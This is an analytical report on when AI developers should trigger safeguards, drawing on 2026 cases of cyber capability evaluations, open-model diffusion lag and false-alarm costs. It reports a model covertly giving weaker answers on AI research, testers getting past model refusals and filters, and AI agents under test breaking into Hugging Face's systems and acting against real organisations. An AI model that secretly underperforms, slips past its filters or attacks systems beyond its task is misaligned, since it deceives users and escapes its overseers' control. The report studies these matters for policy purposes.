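### The hidden limits on AI research

The restriction that affected the fewest requests drew the angriest reaction. Fable 5's 319-page system card, which describes its safety tests, disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development and not tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

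Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected responses to the limits from both longstanding critics of Anthropic and AI safety experts who usually side with it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his research in such an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the limits would hamper AI work in cancer and Alzheimer's research. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else's. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier and praised the release, thought the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

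Anthropic apologised within a day and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. Its explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, was that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic had thought a hidden safeguard could be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. It warned that the change might cause more false positives for a while.

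When a safeguard sometimes secretly restricts a model's answers about AI research, a count of false positives misses most of the harm. Anyone who knows this happens cannot tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's limits or a deliberate restriction. That casts doubt on every answer about AI research, including the great majority that the safeguard never affected.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the damage went beyond Anthropic. He wrote that the policy greatly raised "the status of the argument that AI safety has been hype" to justify monopolistic behaviour.

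### Delay and staff time

Anthropic chose broad filters partly to avoid delay. It estimated that waiting for better biology filters would have postponed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. Releasing the model with crude filters let the company sell it to most customers straight away, but biologists and security researchers faced most of the false alarms.

This changes the previous section's example, in which a developer bears only a tenth of L and so acts too late. If filters also let the developer pass nine tenths of C to its users, it bears a tenth of each loss, so the ratio between them and its threshold match society's again. The developer then has less reason to delay the trigger, but also less reason to fix the filters.

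A government can also impose delay. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the United States ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's filters and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code.

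If that account is right, the order was a false alarm about a safeguard, and it hurt all of the model's users. Anthropic has an obvious interest in telling it this way, although outsiders can check the comparison with other models. The users who lost access included people defending computer systems, and Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reported warnings from cybersecurity experts that the restriction could backfire. Some of the harm also outlasted the order, because Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

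Staff time is harder to measure. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving people from various teams. It did not say what those people had been doing before. Engineers have to build filters into every product, and other staff have to answer complaints and decide who gets an exemption. If the same people would otherwise have been studying whether models pursue goals their makers did not intend, or fixing ordinary security holes, an unnecessary filter makes the company less safe in other ways. The figures for computing and refusals don't include this loss.

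### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

Ball's complaint has a well-known precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text, but withheld the largest version. It feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

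By then, withholding the model could achieve little, because two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own replica in August. They had trained it with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

People still cite GPT-2 because it was the first language model that a leading AI company publicly held back as too risky, and it now looks weak. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure that it was right, so the episode is weaker evidence than sceptics suggest that companies exaggerate danger, whether from sincere worry or for publicity. The absence of visible misuse by November also doesn't show that nothing would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February, before anyone had studied the smaller ones.

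The direct harm was small. Outside researchers waited nine months for a model that some could rebuild. The damage to credibility has lasted much longer, partly because OpenAI had not said beforehand what ability would make a model too dangerous to publish. Nobody could check whether GPT-2 had that ability, so critics judged the decision by what happened afterwards. A developer that publishes a capability trigger has some protection against this, because it can point to the test result that set off the trigger.

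### Do people ignore warnings after false alarms?

Tornado warnings offer the best evidence on whether false alarms make later warnings less effective, because American forecasters have issued thousands of them and about three in four have been false. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings, controlling for other influences on casualties. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher.

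Simmons and Sutter also found that the harm from more false alarms roughly matched the benefit of longer warning times. They concluded that the National Weather Service would need better forecasts to reduce casualties, because issuing warnings more readily or more sparingly would not be enough.

Their study measured deaths and injuries but could not observe what people thought when a warning came. Surveys give a less consistent picture. Joseph Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, even though a county's false alarm rate did not predict how often its residents thought warnings were false. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They found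 that the actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter, and that people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. These answers were self-reports, and people may overstate how often they take shelter.

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect people's decisions in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Volunteers decided over many rounds whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. False alarms made people less willing to follow the advice, but reducing false alarms slightly made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of frost made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

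These studies suggest that false alarms probably do some damage, though not inevitably. I would not assume the effect is the same size for AI as for tornadoes. A tornado warning sends a household to the basement for half an hour, and by evening everyone knows whether a tornado came. An AI trigger mainly binds a company, it may fire only once every year or two, and nobody may ever find out whether the model was dangerous. In that case, legislators and company staff would judge the alarm by the disruption they could see, such as a blocked question about mitochondria.

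LeClerc and Joslyn's result about probabilities suggests that developers could include probabilities in their warnings. A company that announces "this model is dangerous" risks its credibility each time. If it says instead that it cannot rule out a 5 percent chance of danger, a harmless outcome is what it told people to expect. Anthropic did roughly this when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, saying it had not determined whether the model needed them.

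### What early spending buys

Some of the money spent on a false alarm may not be wasted. Anthropic argued in 2025 that activating the safeguards early let it develop, test and refine them before they were needed. One safeguard limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its model weights, so that a thief copying the large weight files would stand out. To set the limits, the company had to learn how data moved through its systems, which also made it better at detecting and responding to intrusions.

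The classifiers support this argument better. The cost of running them fell about twentyfold in a year, while Anthropic was using them on real products and paying people to attack them. A company that waited for proof of danger would have had to install the expensive version in a hurry or delay its model while it developed the cheaper one.

The calculation should subtract the value of this practice from C. If a false alarm costs 1 and saves 0.4 on preparations for a later model, its net cost is 0.6, and the optimist's threshold falls from 10 percent to about 6 percent. The deduction is smaller if later models need different safeguards, and it disappears if none of them is dangerous. The practice also benefits the wrong people. Anthropic gained the experience from Fable 5's first biology filter, while the biologists whose questions it blocked got a less capable model for two months.

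A developer can get some practice with a filter without blocking real users. Cunningham and colleagues measured their newest filter's refusal rate by running it in the background on a month of real traffic and recording what it flagged, without changing any answers. A background trial cannot show how users or attackers would react to being blocked. But before the filter affects any customers, the trial can show a company how many harmless questions it would flag.

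## What does a late trigger cost, and can the damage be undone?

A developer that discovers a false alarm can stop most of the losses by loosening the filters or releasing the model. The damage from a late trigger is harder to undo, because the capability may have spread before the developer acts. The extent of that damage depends largely on two periods. The **lead time** is how long safeguards take to build once the trigger has fired. The **diffusion lag** is how long it takes for people the developer cannot control to get the same capability.

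### How much protection is left

Suppose openly released models match the leading closed ones after nine months. A closed model becomes dangerous in January, but its trigger fires six months late, in July. If the safeguards are ready that day, they protect the public for three months instead of nine, because in October anyone can download an equally capable model. If the safeguards take another three months to build, they won't be ready until October, when attackers can use the open model instead.

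In general:

**months of protection = diffusion lag − months late − lead time**

The answer is never less than zero. The table applies the formula to three diffusion lags.

| Diffusion lag | Trigger on time, safeguards ready | Trigger on time, three months to build | Trigger six months late, safeguards ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 0.5 months |
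| 4 months | 4 months | 1 month | none |

The nine-month lag is invented, but the other two are close to measurements that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists in *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI put the lag in general ability at four months in May 2026 and the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months that October. On either figure, a trigger that fires six months late leaves almost no protection.

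The formula slightly understates the value of late safeguards. Even after open models catch up, some attackers will keep using a closed model because it is convenient or because they lack the skill or hardware to run an open one, so a filter will still stop a few of them.

A developer can cancel out the lead time by setting the trigger to fire that much earlier. An even earlier trigger adds no protection for the current model, so the lead time is roughly the smallest safety buffer worth having.

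A short diffusion lag should also raise the threshold. L, the loss from a late trigger, counts only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, and they prevent little once an equally capable open model exists. Suppose the pessimist's L of 99 assumes that safeguards would prevent harm of 11 a month for nine months. With a four-month lag, L falls to 44 and the pessimist's threshold rises from 1 percent to about 2.2 percent. If the optimist's L of 9 shrinks in the same proportion, to 4, the optimist's threshold rises from 10 percent to 20 percent.

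This assumes that C, the cost of a false alarm, stays the same. If the developer switched a filter off once it became pointless, the filter's computing bill would shrink along with the lag, and the threshold would not move. But the developer could not recover money already spent on a secure data centre. Faster diffusion therefore weakens a single company's case for expensive security more than its case for cheap filters. A pessimist would instead conclude from the same sums that every developer should adopt the trigger, because that would lengthen the lag.

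### How a capability spreads

The fastest route is usually a rival company's release. This does less damage than publishing a model's weights because the rival may have its own safeguards, but an attacker can choose the company with the weakest ones.

Open-weight models are the main reason a late trigger can do permanent damage, since nobody can withdraw one the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June. Their safeguards may do little even before anyone removes them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused its hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again.

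Capabilities spread further as costs fall. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Developers can also train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, which is called distillation, so Anthropic tried to detect it with filters on Fable 5. AISI estimated that a full-length run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

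Theft can eliminate the lag. A thief who copies the weights on the day training ends has the capability before any customer does. An intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself, while a criminal might sell it or post it online.

### How far open models trail

Estimates of the lag differ because researchers use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on material resembling a public test, which raises its score without improving its other work as much.

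| Measured by | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2025 models | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
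| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's two figures suggest the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models has narrowed, but Epoch AI's newer figure falls at the top of AISI's 2026 range, so the trend is unclear. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their full ability. It also warns that its figures do not predict how quickly open models will reproduce a sudden jump. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

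These studies measure the lag from the date a company released its model. If the company finished the model months earlier and kept it private, its head start was longer, provided nobody stole the weights. A developer can therefore gain time by testing for dangerous capabilities during training instead of shortly before release.

### Why security takes longest to build

A developer that already runs filters can strengthen them in weeks. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. It released the model with stronger safeguards 27 days later. OpenAI had been improving its cyber safeguards with every release since February, so it spent those 27 days extending an existing system.

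Protecting the weights takes longer. They have to be on the machines that answer users' questions, and researchers need them for experiments, so there are many places to guard and many people who might make a mistake or take a bribe. A single theft also does more damage than one dangerous question getting past a filter, because the thief gets the whole model.

RAND, an American research organisation, has defined security levels for model weights. The highest, SL5, should withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. Anthropic quotes RAND's finding that SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Anthropic implemented its own ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but it thinks higher levels may be impossible for a company acting alone. It gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy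 in February 2026.

If RAND is right, a single company cannot protect its weights from the strongest states, however early the trigger fires. An extra year of safety buffer would not help, because the company cannot build the safeguard at all. A trigger can still help protect the weights from criminals and weaker governments, and a national government can use it to decide when to offer help.

Tighter security also interrupts the research it protects. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new rules, which included isolated test environments and encrypted weights. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping certain training for two weeks. OpenAI held back one large training run until 28 August, and some smaller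 experiments were still on hold in September.

AISI had a similar experience. In August it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations, and it suspended its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the repairs, including tighter control of internet access and live monitoring. Most testing resumed around 1 October. Several teams, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), needed weeks to secure a set of tests, a much smaller job than securing an AI company.

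These lead times suggest that filters and weight security need separate triggers. If the same test result triggers both, either the filters annoy users long before they are needed or the security is ready too late.

### Which companies had a cyber threshold

AI hacking ability advanced so quickly in 2026 that several of these delays show up within that one year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared what three leading companies had promised to do about it.

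| Company and date of policy | Cyber thresholds | What would set them off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Two | *High*: removing the bottlenecks that stop attackers working at scale. *Critical*: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One | Giving enough help with major attacks to add severe expected harm |
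| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | An earlier version described a worrying level of ability but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided. The 2026 version dropped the category |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow, so a model can cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Neither of the other two policies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anterola and colleagues worry that when companies' triggers can't be compared, a company with a weak trigger can claim to be as careful as its rivals, putting pressure on them to loosen theirs.

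Anterola and colleagues cite a METR count in which three of twelve published safety policies contained no capability thresholds for any danger.

### From February to December 2026

In February OpenAI released the first model that it treated as reaching its High threshold for hacking ability. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, and it performed about as well on AISI's shorter hacking tasks as the best closed models of February. Safeguards on those closed models had kept that level of ability out of general circulation for about four months.

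Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. AISI tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of its ten attempts.

Anthropic kept the model from the public because of its hacking ability, although it had no cyber threshold requiring this. A company can evidently be cautious without a trigger, but outsiders had no advance promise they could check, and governments had to arrange access case by case. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the White House was still negotiating for access to the model in April. The National Security Agency and the government's AI testing centre had it, but CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, did not.

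Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival lasted only weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, and that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Keeping Mythos Preview private could still limit harm from that model, but it could not stop other models from developing similar abilities.

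In July, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, examined Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so.

That single success makes the gap look smaller than it was. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview and 28.5 for the best American models by July. Its average was close to the 16 steps AISI recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which suggests a lag of about five months. On a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome in 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it in 20 on average.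 Anyone who sets a trigger has to decide whether a rival has matched a capability when it succeeds once or only when it succeeds reliably, given that a patient attacker may need just one success.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. In OpenAI's tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's public release as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI at first limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

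The security firm Irregular also found a sharp improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, up from 14 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Astra may therefore have been only slightly past the Critical line in September, and that is the stage at which a trigger is supposed to fire.

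### The December test

On 1 December, government testers at AISI published their own evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

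Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra got through it in all 12 runs, and half the runs took no more than about 15 hours and $168 of computing. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Tests therefore have a lead time too, and five months is about as long as open models take to catch up. A testing body that starts building a harder test only after a model has beaten the old one may finish too late to give anyone warning.

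*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists reasons for caution about the results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Unlike most real companies' systems, the network was small and used no cloud services. It had automatic protection but lacked the latest security updates and had no staff to respond to an intrusion. On the other hand, AISI did not measure how much further a skilled human could get with a model's help, or what a larger budget would achieve.

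The December result shows that these models can attack a reasonably well-defended network. We don't yet know how often they would succeed against a company with alert defenders, or how much of this ability reaches ordinary users through the safeguards.

AISI published its evidence about three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. If OpenAI's trigger had depended on outside confirmation, about half of a six-to-seven-month lag would have passed before it fired. Instead, OpenAI began tightening its safeguards in August, when it could not rule the capability out.

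| Capability | First closed model | Matched by a rival | Matched by an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability of February's best models | OpenAI's first High-rated model, February | Claude Opus 4.6, February | GLM-5.2, June, on short tasks |
| Completing The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-5.5, within weeks | Kimi K3, July, once in ten attempts |
| OpenAI's Critical level | GPT-6 Astra, September | AISI has yet to publish other companies' results on Zero Energy | No published match by early December |

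### Damage before release

OpenAI's trigger did not prevent every incident in 2026, because some happened during testing. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real computer systems during security tests that summer. Most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested the safeguards it used for the public and concluded that they would have prevented the incident, but the company had not been applying them to its own experiments. If a model can attack other systems on its own initiative, safeguards that trigger only at release are late by the entire testing period. OpenAI's August measures therefore also covered training and internal tests.

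### How much harm has followed

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If an unprotected model raised that by 1 percent, a trigger six months late would cost about $2.5 billion. The 1 percent is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the increase. Harm would also depend on how the company offered the model, so Anterola and colleagues multiply it by a factor that is 1 for a model on public sale, less than 1 for one limited to vetted users, and potentially more than 1 for open weights.

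There was little evidence of real harm until the autumn. In September Martin reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI. The agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Resale is another way for access to closed models to spread, and it doesn't require stealing their weights.

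The NCSC added that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The evidence up to December fits two readings. The optimistic one is that this is a problem of scale that ordinary security would solve. The pessimistic one is that the open models attackers now have correspond to closed models from the spring, before Astra, and that the effects of the newer models are yet to come.

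Some of this harm is reversible. A software company can fix a flaw, and stolen passwords lose their value when people change them. But victims cannot take back leaked medical records, and nobody can recall an open model that can find new flaws. Late triggers for hacking may do less harm in the long run than late triggers for biological weapons, because defenders can repair software faster than societies can develop and distribute a vaccine.

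### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, argues that governments and companies should make better use of the diffusion lag by strengthening their defences, instead of trying to stop capabilities from spreading. In a 2025 essay she called the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks attempts to contain a capability will fail because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Toner takes misuse seriously, so she is not an optimist in this report's sense, but her argument is among the best available to people who think late triggers do limited damage.

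In hacking, the argument is roughly that attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so if defenders get the strongest models first, they can find and fix many flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Each fix protects everyone who installs it. AISI likewise describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed models. On this view, a company should give defenders its model early, and a trigger that delays their access also does harm.

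Rapid progress also helps defenders. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task a leading model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, when open models catch up with a closed model after six and a half months, the newest closed models can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long. Defenders who always have the newest model stay ahead, although attackers' tools keep improving too.

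Companies have acted on this idea. OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted model in August, after many of them had complained that the leading models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Defenders are also finding far more flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, saying that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in one month.

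Open models can also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

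That difference in speed is the main weakness of the buffer argument. The NCSC's Dave Chismon warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can accept a model's failed attempts, but a hospital that lets a model rewrite its systems may shut down its own wards. A fix also protects only people who have installed it. Epoch AI reported in October that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so defenders need to distribute it faster as attackers' models improve.

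### Early notice without early restriction

Anyone who relies on adaptation buffers still needs a timely trigger, because defenders cannot prepare for a capability they haven't heard about. But they may want the trigger to set off a public warning that the capability has arrived, instead of a restriction on the model. A restriction protects the public only until others catch up, while a warning can lead to lasting repairs. A false alarm also does much less harm if it results in a warning instead of a restriction.

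OpenAI's August announcement served as a warning of this kind. If open models reach Astra's level six to seven months after its release, they will do so in March or early April 2027, or in January on AISI's shorter estimate. On the longer estimate, organisations that began preparing on 7 August will have had seven or eight months, while those that waited for AISI's December test results have three or four. On the shorter estimate, those that waited may have only about a month.

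## How far ahead of the danger can early-warning tests place the trigger?

A developer can cover the lead time by tying the trigger to a precursor capability, an easier ability that a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing.

Failing a biology quiz is reassuring only if any model that can coach a novice through making a weapon can also answer the quiz questions. If a model can get the same result another way, perhaps with a specialised tool, it could become dangerous while still failing the quiz.

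Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used one early-warning checkpoint for two thresholds, one for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI development. Anthropic considered both ruled out as long as a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model reached this checkpoint, Anthropic would aim to have its ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, publish an update, and start testing for the thresholds themselves, but the model would not need the full safeguards immediately.

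The checkpoint replaced an earlier trigger in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which required stronger safeguards for models able to copy themselves and adapt without human help. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify ASL-3.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A model that fails an easy test can be ruled out as dangerous, because nearly every dangerous model would pass. A developer can rule danger in only with a test so hard that nearly every harmless model would fail it. If a model passes the easy test but fails the hard one, nobody can show whether it is safe or dangerous.

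Karnofsky warned in 2024 that once models improved, the companies' easy tests would provide neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger. He proposed pairing each capability trigger with a **limit eval**, the hardest relevant test that a developer could in principle run within a year or so and use to make decisions.

In the hacking test, people as skilled as a moderately capable state's cyber staff would use the model to attempt attacks as difficult as those of the top intelligence services, on organisations that had agreed to be targets. In the persuasion test, an expert would build a campaign around an AI chatbot, and a randomised experiment would compare the campaign's cost per changed vote with that of television advertising or canvassing. As a precedent for testing weapons design, Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American nuclear laboratory asked physicists who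 had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

A model that passed a limit eval might still be harmless, since success in a controlled test does not guarantee success in the world. But developers would have no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky argues that they should assume a strong possibility of danger and accept burdensome safeguards. A limit eval also helps developers design less demanding tests, because once they have described the hard task, they can look for easier ones that a model would have to manage first.

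Neither kind of test gives a good warning on its own. A biology quiz may trigger safeguards years early, while a limit eval triggers them when the danger has probably arrived. The developer has to choose a trigger point between them, which sets the size of the safety buffer.

### Buffers in company policies

Anthropic's first policy set this distance at a sixfold increase in effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustration in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that pace, a sixfold buffer would last just under ten months. With tests every three months, a model could cross the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, leaving a little under seven months. If progress were twice as fast, the buffer would last about five months, and a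 late discovery could leave only about two.

Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer in October 2024, explaining in the policy's changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say confidently how large a buffer should be. The company instead had to show that each model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Under this rule, the buffer can range from generous to almost none, depending on how cautious the people judging the evidence are.

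The current version, from July 2026, has neither the sixfold buffer nor the software checkpoint. Once a model crosses a threshold, this version asks developers for strong arguments that the risk is low. For its threshold on automated AI research, it adds that "it may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards.

Google DeepMind's framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. As a buffer, Google DeepMind (2024) promised "early warning evaluations", run often enough to give notice before a model reached one of these levels. If a model passed the tests, that would trigger a plan for security and deployment safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) kept these tests and said the company also applies safeguards before models reach specific levels, as a normal part of development.

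In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, alongside the critical ones. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but objected that the framework still relied on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Outsiders would therefore struggle to check whether the tests give Google enough time to build the safeguards it would need.

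Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, and nobody can tell how large a company's safety margin is if the company has not said where the danger begins.

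### How large the buffer has to be

The necessary buffer depends on how long the safeguards take to build and how quickly models improve. If ability doubles at a steady rate:

**buffer = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)**

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure a model's **time horizon** on software work, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

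Safeguards that take nine months therefore need 2.5 doublings of notice, so the trigger has to sit at about 1/5.7 of the dangerous task length (2^2.5 is about 5.7). If a model became dangerous when it could do a working month of software tasks, about 160 hours, the trigger would have to sit at about 28 hours, roughly where public models already are. The 160-hour threshold is hypothetical, but a developer who feared that level would have to start on the safeguards now.

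Tests take place at intervals, so the buffer must also cover the time until the next test. The table shows how quickly the buffer grows, and includes the older trend described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), in which software horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025.

| Doubling time | Buffer for nine months' work | Buffer with six months between tests |
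|---|---|---|
| About 6 months (software, 2019 to 2025) | 2.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI's February estimate for hacking) | 3.8 times | 9 times |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 5.7 times | 18 times |
| 1.8 months (if progress doubled in speed again) | 32 times | about 320 times |

When progress is this fast, testing more often or building safeguards sooner helps more than debating where the danger lies. A developer that cut the lead time from nine months to three would need a buffer of only 1.8 times at METR's current pace, before allowing for gaps between tests.

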